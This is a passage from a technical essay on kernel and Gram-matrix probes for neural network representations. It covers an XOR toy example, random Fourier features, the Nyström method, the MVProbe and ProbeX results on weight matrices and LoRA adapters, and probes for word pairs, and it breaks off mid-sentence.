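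With the RBF kernel, Ky is 0.40y instead of 0, so the label is now readable, but only from the weakest component. Kernel PCA orders components by variance without using the labels, so a researcher who kept the first two would discard the one that carries the label. Any study that fits a linear classifier to a few leading kernel components, as Montavon and colleagues did, runs this risk. Even with all the components, y is harder to learn than a label that follows x₁. Kernel ridge regression with a penalty of 1 keeps 46% of the x₁ label but only 29% of y.

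In *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?*, Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026) propose a way to measure this gap. Besides the usual test of predicting the label from the representation, they predict the representation linearly from the label and record the share of its variance explained. For the RBF features of the four points, the usual test gives a perfect score, while the reverse test gives 0.40/(0.86 + 0.86 + 0.40), or about 0.19. A single label can explain at most the largest component's share of the variance, here 0.41. For the centred squared kernel, the label explains all the variance.

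A similar imbalance can arise when a network computes XOR itself. In the toy network in *Compressed Computation* (2025), linear probes can read both an input property and its XOR with another property. The probe weights for the XOR are about 2.4 times as large overall, so a probe with a penalty on large weights tends to favour the input property.

### What the width of the RBF kernel changes

The eigenvalue of 0.40 depends on the width of the RBF kernel, since exp(−d²/4) sets σ² = 2. With σ² = 20, all four points are highly similar, and the eigenvalues are 0.18 for each coordinate and 0.009 for the label, a ratio of 20 to 1. A wide RBF kernel therefore behaves almost like a linear one. With a very narrow kernel, all the eigenvalues approach 1 and K approaches the identity matrix. Every label is then equally easy to fit, but a new point has almost no similarity to any of the old ones, so the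 probe has nothing to base a prediction on.

Researchers sometimes set the kernel width without tuning it. *Probing Low-Level Acoustic Attribute Encoding in CLAP Audio Embeddings* (2026) scales each embedding to length 1 and uses exp(−d²) throughout. Doing the same with the four points would give eigenvalues of 0.98 for each coordinate and 0.75 for the label, which suits XOR much better than exp(−d²/4) does.

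Being able to fit all four points is also weak evidence that a probe has found the rule. Ravfogel and colleagues note that an RBF Gram matrix has full rank whatever its size, which means that (as long as no two points coincide) some set of weights will fit any labels at all, including random ones. A better test is to fit the probe to three corners, with no penalty, and predict the fourth. When P is the missing corner, the correct answer is 1, and the predictions are:

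| Probe | Prediction for P |
|---|---|
| Linear, with a constant | −3 |
| exp(−d²/4) | −0.87 |
| (x·x′ + 1)² | −0.09 |
| (x·x′)² | 1 |

Only the squared kernel labels P correctly. The RBF kernel favours functions that change gradually with distance, and P's nearest neighbours, Q and R, are both labelled −1. Real datasets usually have many points near each corner, so an RBF probe would do well on new points. It would still learn the four regions separately, whereas the squared kernel has the rule built in.

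### Random Fourier features

A kernel matrix for a million inputs has a trillion entries. Rahimi and Recht (2007), in *Random Features for Large-Scale Kernel Machines*, avoid computing it by giving each input a list of D random features whose inner products approximate the kernel. One version of the features is

zⱼ(x) = √(2/D) · cos(ωⱼ·x + bⱼ), for j = 1, …, D.

Each feature projects x onto a random direction ωⱼ, shifts the result by a random amount bⱼ between 0 and 2π, and takes the cosine. A linear probe on z(x) then approximates a kernel probe.

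The kernel determines the distribution of the random directions, or frequencies. Bochner's theorem states that a continuous kernel that depends only on x − x′, and equals 1 when the two points coincide, is the Fourier transform of a probability distribution. If ω is drawn from that distribution, the average of cos(ω·(x − x′)) is k(x, x′). For an RBF kernel, the distribution is normal with variance 1/σ² in every coordinate, so for exp(−d²/4) the variance is 1/2.

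The features work because of the identity 2 cos u cos v = cos(u − v) + cos(u + v). When u = ω·x + b and v = ω·x′ + b, the shift b cancels in u − v and leaves cos(ω·(x − x′)), which averages to the kernel. The sum u + v contains 2b, which is spread evenly around the circle, so cos(u + v) averages to 0.

The inner product z(x)·z(x′) is an average of D independent random terms, so its typical error is proportional to 1/√D. *On The Relative Error of Random Fourier Features for Preserving Kernel Distance* (2022) gives the variance of cos(ω·δ), where δ = x − x′, as (1 + k(2δ) − 2k(δ)²)/2. For neighbouring corners of the square, this variance is 0.37 and the random shift adds 0.5, so the typical error is about 0.93/√D. The true similarity is 0.37, and the typical error is 0.09 with 100 features and 0.009 with 10,000.

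Rahimi and Recht also describe a version that uses the cosine and sine of ω·x in place of the random shift. They show that with D such pairs, the chance of an error of at least ε in any one similarity is at most 2 exp(−Dε²/2). Summing this bound over all pairs of inputs shows that about 4,600 cosine–sine pairs are enough to estimate every similarity among 10,000 inputs to within 0.1, with 99% probability. Those features would take up nearly as much memory as K. But for a million inputs, about 6,400 pairs are enough. Neither number depends on the dimension of the activations.

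The approximation works better on some datasets than on others. On a dataset of 32,000 census records, Rahimi and Recht trained a linear model on 500 random Fourier features in 9 seconds and got an error of 14.9%, against 15.1% for an exact kernel method that took 7 minutes. On a forest dataset with 522,000 examples, 5,000 features gave an error of 11.6%, while the exact method reached 2.2% after 44 hours. They suggest that Fourier features suit tasks that mostly need smooth interpolation, and do worse when a model has to memorise many local details.

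### A single cosine

One cosine feature is enough to separate the four points. The feature cos(π(x₁ + x₂)/2) equals cos(π) = −1 at P, cos(0) = 1 at Q and R, and cos(−π) = −1 at S. These values equal −y, so a linear probe on this feature with weight −1 gives every label correctly. Apart from scaling, the feature has the form of a random Fourier feature with ω = (π/2, π/2) and b = 0.

A randomly drawn feature would rarely be this good. For a feature with frequency ω = (ω₁, ω₂) and shift b, the average of y·cos(ω·x + b) over the four points is −cos b · sin ω₁ · sin ω₂. The absolute value of this average can reach 1, but it is typically about 0.22 when frequencies are drawn for the kernel exp(−d²/4). A probe on random features compensates by combining many weak features.

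A linear probe on enough random features can succeed on nearly anything. Kutluozen and colleagues use Rahimi and Recht's result to show that, with enough random features, a linear readout can approximate any target in the kernel's family of functions as closely as desired. When a linear probe on thousands of random features reads a property, its success may therefore be due mostly to the random features. The old objection to complex probes applies here too, because the random features are part of the probe.

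### Random linear projections

Without the cosine, random features approximate the linear kernel instead of an RBF kernel, no matter how many are used. A random linear projection computes r·x for a random direction r. If the entries of r are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1, the average of (r·x)(r·x′) approaches the linear kernel x·x′ as the number of directions grows.

Every projection gives P and S opposite values, and likewise Q and R, so the average of y times the projection is exactly 0 in every direction. Adding more projections, even a million, does not help a linear probe.

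Rahimi and Recht mention earlier work that used random projections to evaluate kernels faster, because short vectors take less time to compare than long ones. But random projections can't replace random Fourier features in an argument about what probes can read. Neither can XXᵀW, the probe that Heo and colleagues apply to weight matrices. It takes weighted sums of ordinary inner products without applying a cosine, the step that lets random Fourier features go beyond a linear probe.

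### The Nyström approximation

The Nyström method also avoids computing the whole kernel matrix, but it uses real data points in place of random frequencies. A researcher picks m of the N points as landmarks and computes two smaller matrices. C is an N × m matrix with the similarity of every point to every landmark, and W is an m × m matrix with the similarities among the landmarks. The approximation is

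K ≈ C W⁺ Cᵀ,

where W⁺ is the pseudo-inverse of W, which equals the ordinary inverse when one exists. *Recursive Sampling for the Nyström Method* (2016) explains the formula geometrically. It replaces each transformed point Φ(x) by its projection onto the space spanned by the transformed landmarks, and then takes inner products as usual.

For N inputs and m landmarks, computing C takes only Nm similarities, and inverting W takes on the order of m³ steps. Williams and Seeger (2001), in *Using the Nystroem Method to Speed Up Kernel Machines*, reduced the time needed to fit a kernel predictor from the order of N³ to the order of m²N. With 10,000 inputs and 1,000 landmarks, that means 10 million similarities instead of 100 million, and about a hundredth of the fitting time. For kernel PCA, *Gain with no Pain* reports time of order Nm² + m³ and memory of order m², compared with N³ and N² for the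 exact method. Ravfogel and colleagues used 1,024-dimensional Nyström features in their experiments on word vectors.

The choice of landmarks can decide whether a probe works. With the kernel exp(−d²/4) and landmarks P and S, each point's two similarities add up to 1.14 for P and S and 0.74 for Q and R, so a linear probe with a constant can separate the labels by putting a threshold between these sums. With P and Q as landmarks, no choice of weights and constant separates the labels. Random sampling is the simplest way to choose landmarks, and *Results, challenges and new steps on RBF approximation and computation* (2026) lists k-means clustering and leverage scores as common alternatives. Leverage scores favour points that the others can't easily replace.

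Nyström features use landmarks from the data, so they can adapt to it in a way that random Fourier features can't. Yang, Li and colleagues show in *Nyström Method vs Random Fourier Features* that when a few eigenvalues of K are much larger than the rest, the extra prediction error from the Nyström method shrinks in proportion to 1/m, compared with the usual 1/√m. They illustrate this with 10,000 points in two groups, each point with 100 added coordinates of pure noise. With 100 samples, the Nyström method classified the points perfectly, while random Fourier features did little better than guessing. But a flat boundary separates the two groups, so the experiment compares the efficiency of the approximations and doesn't test them on labels that a linear probe would miss.

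The Nyström method can't make a linear kernel separate the four points either. With P and Q as landmarks, it reproduces their linear Gram matrix exactly, so Ky is still 0. It also reproduces the squared kernel's Gram matrix exactly with the same landmarks, and Ky is then 8y.

### Pairs or nonlinearity

Schölkopf and colleagues' experiment on handwritten digits makes it possible to check this on real data, because it varies the kernel and keeps everything else the same. They computed kernel principal components from 3,000 images of 256 pixels each, trained a linear classifier on the components, and measured its error on 2,007 test images:

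| Number of components | Degree 1 | Degree 2 | Degree 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 9.6% | 8.8% | 9.1% |
| 256 | 8.7% | 5.5% | 5.2% |
| 2,048 | not available | 4.9% | 4.0% |

Degree 1 is the linear kernel, so that column shows the results of ordinary PCA. Its error of 8.7% is close to the 8.9% of a linear classifier trained directly on the pixels. Squaring the same inner products reduced the error to 5.5% with the same number of components. Nonlinear kernels can also supply more components than there are pixels, and using these extra components reduced the error further.

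Algebra gives the same conclusion for any kernel. If the rows of a matrix F are the transformed points Φ(xᵢ), then K = FFᵀ and Kα = F(Fᵀα). This is the linear-kernel identity with F in place of H, so every kernel probe is a linear probe on Φ(x). When the label belongs to a single point, arranging the data in pairs therefore never produces a score that a linear probe on Φ(x) could not. The product x₁x₂ and the single cosine both solve the four-point problem from one activation at a time. Pairwise similarities make it possible to use a Φ with millions of coordinates, or infinitely many, with little computation.

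Some recent probing studies use kernels this way, as one kind of nonlinear probe. The study of CLAP, a model that represents sounds, fits RBF kernel regression alongside a linear probe and a small neural network, and treats the kernel regression's score as a rough ceiling for nonlinear probes. *Catching rationalization in the act* (2026) probes language models with the kernel exp(−√((x − x′)ᵀM(x − x′))/L), where L sets the width and M is a matrix trained to give more weight to the directions that affect the prediction. If such a probe beats a linear one, the natural explanation is that the network encodes the property nonlinearly. To credit the pairwise comparisons themselves, a researcher would have to show that the kernel probe also beats a probe that applies the same nonlinear features to each activation separately, with the same penalty. For labels on single points, such an advantage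 is mathematically impossible.

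## Gram-based probes of weight matrices

Pairwise comparisons can help when one label describes a whole matrix instead of a single row. Heo and colleagues' method, MVProbe, works on such data. Here X is the weight matrix of one layer in a trained network. Each row holds the weights one neuron gives to its inputs, and each column corresponds to one input.

The word "probe" also has a different meaning here. *Deep Linear Probe Generators for Weight Space Learning* (Kahana, Horwitz and colleagues, 2025) describes probing a network as passing learned inputs through it and training a predictor on the outputs. A probe is then an input vector u, and Xu is one layer's response to it. A separate classifier turns the responses into predictions.

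### Predicting a network's training classes

Public repositories hold more than a million models, many of them poorly documented. Horwitz, Cavia and colleagues (2024), in *Learning on Model Weights using Tree Experts*, tried to recover some of the missing information from the weights. For their benchmark, Model Jungle, they took four pretrained image networks and fine-tuned 1,000 copies of each, training them further on new data. Each copy learned a random 50 of the 100 classes in CIFAR-100, and the task is to predict which 50. Random guessing is 50% accurate.

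The task is much easier because the copies share a starting point. In a preliminary experiment, Horwitz and colleagues trained 500 small networks from the same lightly pretrained weights and another 500 from separate random weights. A linear classifier on the weights reached 84.4% accuracy for the networks with a common start and 50.2% for the others. Random differences in the starting weights had obscured the effects of the training classes.

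A linear classifier on a large layer needs a weight for every entry of X and every class, which can add up to more than a billion weights. Horwitz and colleagues reduced this number with ProbeX, which learns 128 probe vectors u. ProbeX multiplies each response Xu by a matrix V that all the probes share, which shortens the response to 128 numbers. It then replaces negative values with zero (the ReLU function), multiplies by a matrix specific to that probe, and adds up the results for all the probes. A final layer predicts the classes from the sum.

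ProbeX has about 2.3 million parameters, against 105 million for the linear classifier on ResNet-101. It was also more accurate, with 84.2% against 71.3%.

### Four branches

MVProbe computes four responses, each with its own learned matrix of r = 128 columns. For an X with m rows and n columns, they are:

| Branch | Size | What one row of the response contains |
|---|---|---|
| XU | m × r | One neuron's weights, projected onto r learned directions |
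| XᵀV | n × r | One input's weights, projected onto r learned directions |
| XXᵀW | m × r | One neuron's similarities to all neurons, in r weighted sums |
| XᵀXZ | n × r | One input's similarities to all inputs, in r weighted sums |

The first two branches are first-order, and the other two use Gram matrices. In the row-kernel probe XXᵀW, each column of W is one set of weights on the columns of XXᵀ.

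MVProbe computes XᵀW first and then multiplies by X, so it never builds the Gram matrix XXᵀ. The result is the same because matrix multiplication is associative. For a 1,280 × 1,280 layer, building XXᵀ and multiplying it by W takes about 2.3 billion multiplications, while X(XᵀW) takes about 0.4 billion. In general, the number of multiplications for X(XᵀW) is proportional to mnr, as it is for XU.

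The next step standardises each response by subtracting the mean of all its entries and dividing by their standard deviation. A linear layer with ReLU then reduces each flattened response to 128 numbers, and a classifier takes the four sets together as input.

Standardisation matters because doubling X doubles XU but quadruples the Gram response, XXᵀW. Heo and colleagues calculate that if the weights are independent and normal with variance σ², the total squared size of XXᵀW is on average n(n + m + 1)σ²/m times that of XU. For a 768 × 768 layer, this ratio is 1,537σ², which is about 15 when σ is 0.1 and 0.15 when σ is 0.01.

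Standardising raised accuracy by an average of 2.8 percentage points over 325 layers. Equalising the sizes of the responses probably doesn't explain all of this gain. Scaling every response to length 1 also makes the sizes equal, but it gave an average accuracy of 73.4% on the four image networks, against 85.9% with standardisation.

### Why the linear identity no longer settles the question

For activations, a Gram probe with a linear kernel is a linear probe, because Kα = H(Hᵀα) = Hw. Here H is fixed while the probe scores its rows, so w = Hᵀα is a fixed vector. In MVProbe, the input X is a weight matrix that changes from one network to the next. XXᵀW = X(XᵀW) still has the form of a row probe, but its probe vectors XᵀW depend on X. The response is therefore quadratic in the weights, and no fixed matrix of probe vectors U can reproduce it for every X.

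The four-point problem shows what this makes possible. Suppose a layer has one input and two neurons, with weights a and b that are each 1 or −1. The label is ab, so it is 1 if the two neurons agree and −1 if they differ. The four possible layers are the points P, Q, R and S, but each point is now a whole matrix with two rows, and its Gram matrix is

XXᵀ = [1, ab; ab, 1],

where the semicolon separates the rows. With W = (0, 1)ᵀ, the response XXᵀW is (ab, 1), and its first entry is the label. The linear kernel solves the problem that defeated it when each point was a single row.

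Comparing the rows lets a probe match the label here, which it could not do by treating them separately, even with nonlinear features. Suppose a probe adds any function f(a) of the first row to any function g(b) of the second. To match the label, f(1) + g(1) and f(−1) + g(−1) would both have to equal 1, so the four terms would sum to 2. But f(1) + g(−1) and f(−1) + g(1) would both have to equal −1, so the same four terms would also have to sum to −2.

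MVProbe's first-order branches can, however, do more than add up separate rows. The matrix product XU treats each row independently, but the branch then passes the whole flattened response through a linear layer and ReLU, which can combine rows. In the example, ab = ReLU(a + b) + ReLU(−a − b) − 1, so two ReLU units are enough to compute the label from the weights themselves. The argument for the Gram branch is again that it makes the label easier to learn, because it supplies the product directly, whereas the first-order branch has to learn it from a limited number of networks.

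### Two matrices that a first-order probe confuses

Heo and colleagues' main theoretical result, Theorem 4.1, concerns information that XU loses outright. Take a layer with one neuron and two inputs, and a single probe U = (1, 0)ᵀ that measures only the first weight. The matrices X₁ = (1, 0) and X₂ = (1, 1) give the same response:

X₁U = X₂U = 1.

The column Gram matrices of X₁ and X₂ are [1, 0; 0, 0] and [1, 1; 1, 1]. Multiplying these by the same U gives (1, 0)ᵀ for X₁ and (1, 1)ᵀ for X₂, so the Gram response separates them.

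The general proof builds such a pair for any U with fewer linearly independent columns than X has columns. Some nonzero vector w is then perpendicular to every probe, so wᵀU = 0. Choose a vector v that isn't perpendicular to every probe and any nonzero vector a, and let X₁ = avᵀ and X₂ = a(v + w)ᵀ. The first-order responses are equal because wᵀU = 0. The Gram responses differ by ‖a‖²w(vᵀU), which is not zero.

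The theorem applies only when there are fewer probes than columns. If U is square and invertible, XU determines X, and a Gram matrix can't add information. In the small example, adding the probe (0, 1)ᵀ reveals the second weight and separates the matrices. Heo and colleagues' experiments meet the theorem's condition, using 128 probes for layers with 256 to 3,072 columns.

The theorem also compares the Gram response only with XU, although MVProbe has a second first-order branch, XᵀV. In the example, XᵀV with V = 1 gives (1, 0)ᵀ for X₁ and (1, 1)ᵀ for X₂, which separates them without a Gram matrix. Heo and colleagues prove in Theorem 4.2 that column probes can separate matrices that row probes cannot. Together, the two theorems show that XU is incomplete, but not that completing it requires similarities.

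Theorem 4.1 also doesn't establish how many pairs the Gram response separates, or whether those pairs matter for the task. Different weight matrices can have the same Gram matrices, too. For example, X and −X have the same XXᵀ and the same XᵀX because the minus signs cancel, although a layer with weights −X gives the opposite outputs before any bias or activation function. All 2 × 2 rotation matrices also share both Gram matrices, since each product is the identity. XU distinguishes X from −X whenever the response isn't zero, which is a good reason to keep the first-order branches.

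Even with all four branches, MVProbe can't tell X from 2X, because standardisation removes the difference in scale.

The paper also states that MVProbe can separate any two matrices that ProbeX can separate when ProbeX has four times as many probes. The proof assumes that all of ProbeX's probe vectors are weighted sums of MVProbe's 128 row probes. Two separately trained sets of vectors would not normally satisfy this assumption.

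### The appeal to kernel PCA and random features

Heo and colleagues describe XXᵀW as learning task-specific directions in the space where kernel PCA finds directions of high variance. They also compare W to random features, except that its entries are learned. Both comparisons are accurate, but XXᵀW has a linear kernel and no cosine, so neither explains why it could extract something that XU can't.

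The nonlinearity in MVProbe's Gram branches comes from multiplying X by itself. A closer precedent is the squared kernel, applied to whole matrices instead of rows. A linear classifier on the entries of XXᵀ compares two networks X and Y through the inner product of their Gram matrices, and

⟨XXᵀ, YYᵀ⟩ = ‖XᵀY‖²,

where the right-hand side is the sum of the squared entries of XᵀY. If X and Y each have a single column, this is (x·y)², the kernel that solved the four-point problem. A researcher could therefore defend the Gram branches by saying that the label depends on products of weights, which is a more specific claim than that kernels reveal hidden structure.

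### Results on fully fine-tuned image networks

The main experiments use ResNet-101 and three vision transformers: SupViT, which learned from labelled images, and MAE and DINO, which learned without labels. Heo and colleagues report these accuracies, in per cent:

| Method or branches | ResNet | SupViT | MAE | DINO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProbeX | 81.61 | 88.08 | 77.11 | 72.54 |
| ProbeX, four times the probes | 87.16 | 90.33 | 77.26 | 73.25 |
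| XU | 90.42 | 89.09 | 78.35 | 74.17 |
| XU and XᵀV | 91.24 | 89.88 | 79.74 | 76.01 |
| XXᵀW and XᵀXZ | 90.22 | 92.04 | 80.57 | 75.82 |
| All four | 92.24 | 92.33 | 81.62 | 78.29 |

On ResNet, most of MVProbe's gain over ProbeX comes without the Gram branches. Replacing ProbeX with the XU branch alone adds 8.8 points, adding XᵀV gives another 0.8, and adding both Gram branches gives another 1.0. ProbeX and the XU branch start from the same kind of response, so the 8.8-point gain must come from how they process it afterwards. ProbeX compresses the response through the shared matrix V, while MVProbe passes all of it to the next layer. For ResNet, that layer alone has about 16.8 million weights, seven times as many as all of ProbeX.

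The ResNet results also count against the idea that Theorem 4.1 explains the improvement. The larger version of ProbeX has 512 probes for a layer with 256 columns, enough to determine X before the compression, but it still scored 3.3 points lower than XU with 128 probes. The extra probes raised ProbeX's accuracy on ResNet by 5.6 points, although Heo and colleagues write that extra probes alone don't improve it.

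The choice of layer accounts for some of the gap between MVProbe and ProbeX on ResNet. Heo and colleagues tested ResNet at layer 67. At layer 59, ProbeX reached 83.2%, and Horwitz and colleagues, who chose the layer by ProbeX's validation accuracy, reported 84.2%. If each method uses its own best layer, the gap is about 8 points instead of 10.6. But MVProbe's lead doesn't depend on one favourable layer, because it beat ProbeX on 311 of 327 layers.

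The Gram branches contributed more on the transformers, where adding them to the first-order pair raised accuracy by 1.9 to 2.5 points. On SupViT, the Gram branches alone did better than the first-order branches alone. The project page by Heo and colleagues gives standard deviations across random seeds of at most 0.37 points for MVProbe, so these gains are unlikely to be noise. But adding two branches also doubles the number of features the classifier receives. The ablation has no version with four first-order branches, which would show how much of the gain comes from similarities rather than extra capacity.

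Heo and colleagues also looked at layers where ProbeX did little better than chance. They measured how well the cosine similarity between two networks' features separates pairs with similar training classes from pairs with dissimilar ones. They used AUROC, the probability that a random similar pair scores higher than a random dissimilar pair (0.5 is chance). On one ResNet layer, the features from XU scored 0.989 and those from the two Gram branches scored 0.786. XU also did better on the SupViT and MAE layers, while the Gram branches did better only on the DINO layer. So ProbeX's failure on most of these layers does not extend to first-order responses in general.

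The common starting point may explain why the Gram branches add so little here. Write a fine-tuned layer as X = X₀ + D, where X₀ holds the pretrained weights and D the change. Then

XXᵀW = X₀X₀ᵀW + X₀DᵀW + DX₀ᵀW + DDᵀW.

The first term is the same for every network, and the next two are linear in D. The last is quadratic, so it is small if fine-tuning changes the weights only slightly. For example, if a weight rises from 10 to 10.1, its square rises by 2.01, of which 2 comes from the linear part and 0.01 from the quadratic part. The Gram branches may therefore behave much like extra first-order branches on these networks. This is an inference from the algebra that Heo and colleagues don't test.

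### Results on Stable Diffusion adapters

The Gram branches have a much larger effect on LoRA adapters for Stable Diffusion, a text-to-image model. An adapter leaves a layer's original weights unchanged and adds a product BA to them. The adapters in Model Jungle have rank 16, so for a 1,280 × 1,280 layer, B has 16 columns and A has 16 rows. Together they contain about 41,000 numbers, compared with 1.6 million in the layer. Horwitz and colleagues use X = BA as the input, without the original weights, so the Gram response consists entirely of the quadratic term that was small for fully fine-tuned networks.

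Each adapter was trained on 5 to 10 photographs of one class in ImageNet, a large image dataset, and the task is to name that class from the adapter's weights. There are two collections of adapters: SD_200 has 25 for each of 200 classes, and SD_1k has 5 for each of 1,000 classes. Some classes never appear in the method's training data. So that the method can predict these too, Horwitz and colleagues train it to map an adapter's weights to a numerical representation of the class name. The prediction is the name with the closest representation.

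| Collection and classes | ProbeX | ProbeX, four times the probes | MVProbe |
|---|---|---|---|
| SD_200, seen in training | 98.48% | 97.72% | 99.80% |
| SD_200, new | 94.01% | 93.53% | 95.53% |
| SD_1k, seen in training | 35.75% | 32.46% | 97.88% |
| SD_1k, new | 52.42% | 51.14% | 97.96% |

ProbeX does better on the new classes of SD_1k than on the familiar ones partly because it chooses among 150 names instead of 850.

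The SD_1k accuracies don't show which branches raised accuracy from 35.75% to 97.88%, but a separate test on layers where ProbeX fails is more informative. On layer 110 of the SD_200 adapters, ProbeX identified 16.0% of the familiar classes, the two first-order branches 13.6%, and all four branches 88.8%. On layer 94 of the SD_1k adapters, the figures were 9.4%, 9.8% and 89.4%. Heo and colleagues picked these layers because ProbeX scored below 26% on them, so the size of the gap isn't typical. But the first-order branches in this test are MVProbe's own, without ProbeX's compression, and the large improvement came only when the Gram branches were added.

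Theorem 4.1 suggests that the first-order branches fail because they have lost the information that distinguishes the adapters. For a matrix of rank 16, this is almost certainly wrong. If U and V each have at least 16 columns and are not specially chosen to miss part of X, then

X = XU (VᵀXU)⁺ VᵀX,

where ⁺ again means the pseudo-inverse. The formula is a version of the Nyström approximation for matrices that aren't symmetric, and it is exact when VᵀXU has the same rank as X. Every factor on the right comes from the two first-order responses. With 128 probes each, XU and XᵀV together therefore determine the whole adapter before standardisation, and standardisation removes only a mean and a scale from each response.

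Horwitz and colleagues' linear classifier on SD_1k supports the same conclusion. It had a weight for every entry of X, so it couldn't miss information the way a narrow set of probes can, but it reached only 38.2% on familiar classes. Overfitting may have contributed, since the classifier had 210 million parameters and only three or four training adapters per class. In any case, the Gram branches seem to have made usable some information that the first-order branches already had.

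### Cancelling a random rotation

The two factors of a LoRA adapter may explain this, though this is an inference that neither group of researchers proposes. Training usually starts with random numbers in A and zeros in B. If A changes little during training and differs between adapters, it scrambles the columns of X differently in each one.

Take two adapters of rank 1 with the same B = (2, 1)ᵀ. The first has A = (1, 0) and the second has A = (0, 1), so

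X₁ = [2, 0; 1, 0] and X₂ = [0, 2; 0, 1].

X₁ and X₂ have no nonzero entries in the same position, so training a linear classifier on X₁ gives it no information about X₂. Their column Gram matrices XᵀX, [5, 0; 0, 0] and [0, 0; 0, 5], also share no nonzero entries. But their row Gram matrices XXᵀ are both [4, 2; 2, 1].

If X = BA, then XXᵀ = B(AAᵀ)Bᵀ. When the rows of A are perpendicular and equally long, like rows taken from a rotation matrix, AAᵀ is a multiple of the identity, so XXᵀ is a multiple of BBᵀ. Random rows nearly satisfy this condition in high dimensions. For two rows with 1,280 independent random entries each, the cosine is typically about ±0.03. A does not cancel in XᵀX = AᵀBᵀBA, because BᵀB separates Aᵀ from A.

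If this explanation is right, XXᵀ should identify adapters of the same class and XᵀX should not. Heo and colleagues' AUROCs for the failing layers fit this closely. Here a similar pair is two adapters of the same class:

| Layer and classes | XU | XXᵀU | XᵀXU |
|---|---|---|---|
| SD_200, layer 110, seen in training | 0.816 | 0.989 | 0.500 |
| SD_200, layer 110, new | 0.771 | 0.917 | 0.498 |
| SD_1k, layer 94, seen in training | 0.855 | 0.995 | 0.507 |
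| SD_1k, layer 94, new | 0.846 | 0.987 | 0.501 |

In all four cases, one Gram matrix performs nearly perfectly and the other is at chance, whereas both should help if similarity structure were useful in general. The two Gram branches perform about equally well on fully fine-tuned networks, which have no random A. On MAE, for example, XXᵀW alone reaches 78.28% and XᵀXZ alone reaches 78.22%.

However, ProbeX still identified 95.3% of the familiar classes when Horwitz and colleagues tested it without ReLU on SD_200. A purely linear method would always be at chance if A scrambled X completely, so the simplest version of the explanation is incomplete.

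The first step of training suggests how a linear signal could survive. Let G be the direction in which training on the images would move the full layer's weights. Starting from B = 0, a plain gradient step makes B proportional to GAᵀ, so X is proportional to GAᵀA. Averaged over random choices of A, AᵀA is a multiple of the identity, so the average X is a multiple of G. For a rank of 16 and 1,280 columns, this average accounts for about 1% of the squared size of a typical X. A linear classifier could detect this signal with many adapters per class but struggle with few, which would fit ProbeX's success on SD_200 and its failure on SD_1k.

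The same calculation shows that XXᵀ does not cancel A perfectly, because B now depends on A and BBᵀ is proportional to (GAᵀ)(GAᵀ)ᵀ. This estimates GGᵀ from 16 random linear projections, so two adapters with the same G would have similar but not identical row Gram matrices. The calculation is only a rough guide, since real training takes hundreds of steps and usually uses a more complicated update rule.

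The explanation also depends on how Horwitz and colleagues initialised the adapters, which neither their paper nor Heo and colleagues' paper reports. *Model-J*, the public copy of the collection on Hugging Face, lists a random seed of 1 for adapter 3757. For fully fine-tuned models, the seed seems to match the model's number, as with seed 200 for MAE model 200 and seed 126 for DINO model 126. The adapters may therefore share a small number of seeds. Adapters with the same seed could have started from the same A, which would leave no rotation between them to cancel.

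The claim that A is random and differs between adapters is therefore still an assumption. Hugging Face hosts the adapters' weight files, so researchers could test it by comparing A across adapters of the same class. If the A matrices were nearly identical, the explanation would fail. If they were unrelated, a good next test would be to retrain all the adapters with the same A and see whether the first-order branches catch up.

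### Activations that form a matrix

MVProbe's results carry over most directly to activations when each sample is a matrix. A text with T tokens gives a T × d matrix H of activations, and a single label can describe the whole text, such as whether it tries to make a chatbot break its rules. EleutherAI's *attention probes* address such tasks by taking a weighted average of the tokens, with weights that depend on the activations. The comparison also includes probes that use only the last token and probes that average all the tokens. H changes from text to text, so the identity that reduced a Gram probe to a linear one doesn't apply.

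The Gram matrix HᵀH has a fixed size of d × d and is the sum of hhᵀ over a text's tokens, where h is one token's activation written as a column. It contains products of coordinates within each token but, unlike the text's other Gram matrix, HHᵀ, no comparisons between tokens. It can still distinguish texts whose average activations are the same. For example, if one text has the one-dimensional activations 1 and −1 and another has 0 and 0, both averages are 0, but HᵀH is 2 for the first text and 0 for the second. However, a probe that squares each activation before averaging would separate them too.

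HHᵀ compares tokens with each other. Its entry for the first two tokens is h₁·h₂, which could show whether the second token repeats the first. Detecting this repetition is the four-point problem with tokens in place of neurons, and no sum of separate functions of the two tokens can solve it. But HHᵀ is hard to use in practice. It is a T × T matrix, so its size changes with the length of the text, and W needs a row for each position. In MVProbe's data, row 5 is the corresponding neuron in every copy of a network, but the fifth tokens of two texts may have nothing in common.

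Texts that pass through the same network also share coordinates, so there is no random rotation for HHᵀ to cancel. Such a rotation would arise if the matrices came from separately trained networks whose activations differed by a rotation. Within a single network, cancelling rotations only discards the directions that a linear probe relies on. The fully fine-tuned image networks, where the Gram branches added 1.0 to 2.5 points, are therefore probably a better guide than the adapters to what a Gram probe would add for texts.

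## Word pairs and syntax trees

The case for Gram matrices is stronger when a label belongs to a pair of data points, such as the grammatical link between two words. A probe for such a label needs both activations as input. The simplest design fits a linear probe to the two vectors joined end to end, but that probe can't detect whether the vectors are the same. A probe that multiplies the vectors can detect this, and the best-known probe for syntax relies on such products.

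### Why an additive score can't compare two words

A linear probe on two concatenated activations x and y has the score f(x, y) = u·x + v·y + c, where u and v are weight vectors and c is a constant. For any two activations a and b,

f(a, a) + f(b, b) = f(a, b) + f(b, a),

because both sides equal u·a + u·b + v·a + v·b + 2c. Suppose the probe gave positive scores to the matching pairs and negative scores to the mixed ones. The left side would then be positive and the right side negative, which is impossible.

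As with the two neurons in the weight-matrix example, applying nonlinear functions to x and y separately doesn't help if the probe only adds their outputs. Subtracting the vectors first doesn't help either, since w·(y − x) is also a sum of one term for x and one for y.

The negative squared distance −‖x − y‖² can identify matching vectors, since it is 0 when x and y are identical and negative otherwise. It expands to 2x·y − x·x − y·y. The last two terms each depend on only one vector, so the comparison must come from the product x·y. If all the vectors have length 1, x·y is enough. This product is a single entry of a linear Gram matrix, so one such entry can supply a comparison that a linear probe on the same two activations can't compute.

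Researchers studying word meanings ran into this problem before large language models existed. In *Do Supervised Distributional Methods Really Learn Lexical Inference Relations?*, Levy, Remus and colleagues (2015) studied classifiers that decide whether one word implies another, as "cat" implies "animal". They found that the classifiers mostly learned whether the second word was a typical category name. In four of five datasets, a classifier given only the second word came within 5 points of the best one given both. The classifiers also accepted mismatched pairs, such as "banana" and "animal", almost as often as true ones. A tuned threshold on the two words' cosine similarity beat every trained classifier in two of the datasets, but it did far worse in another, where many of the wrong pairs were also closely related words.

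Levy and colleagues explain the failure by the missing product x·y, and add that polynomial kernels have the same flaw. That second claim is too strong. A quadratic kernel compares the pair (x, y) with a training pair (s, t) through

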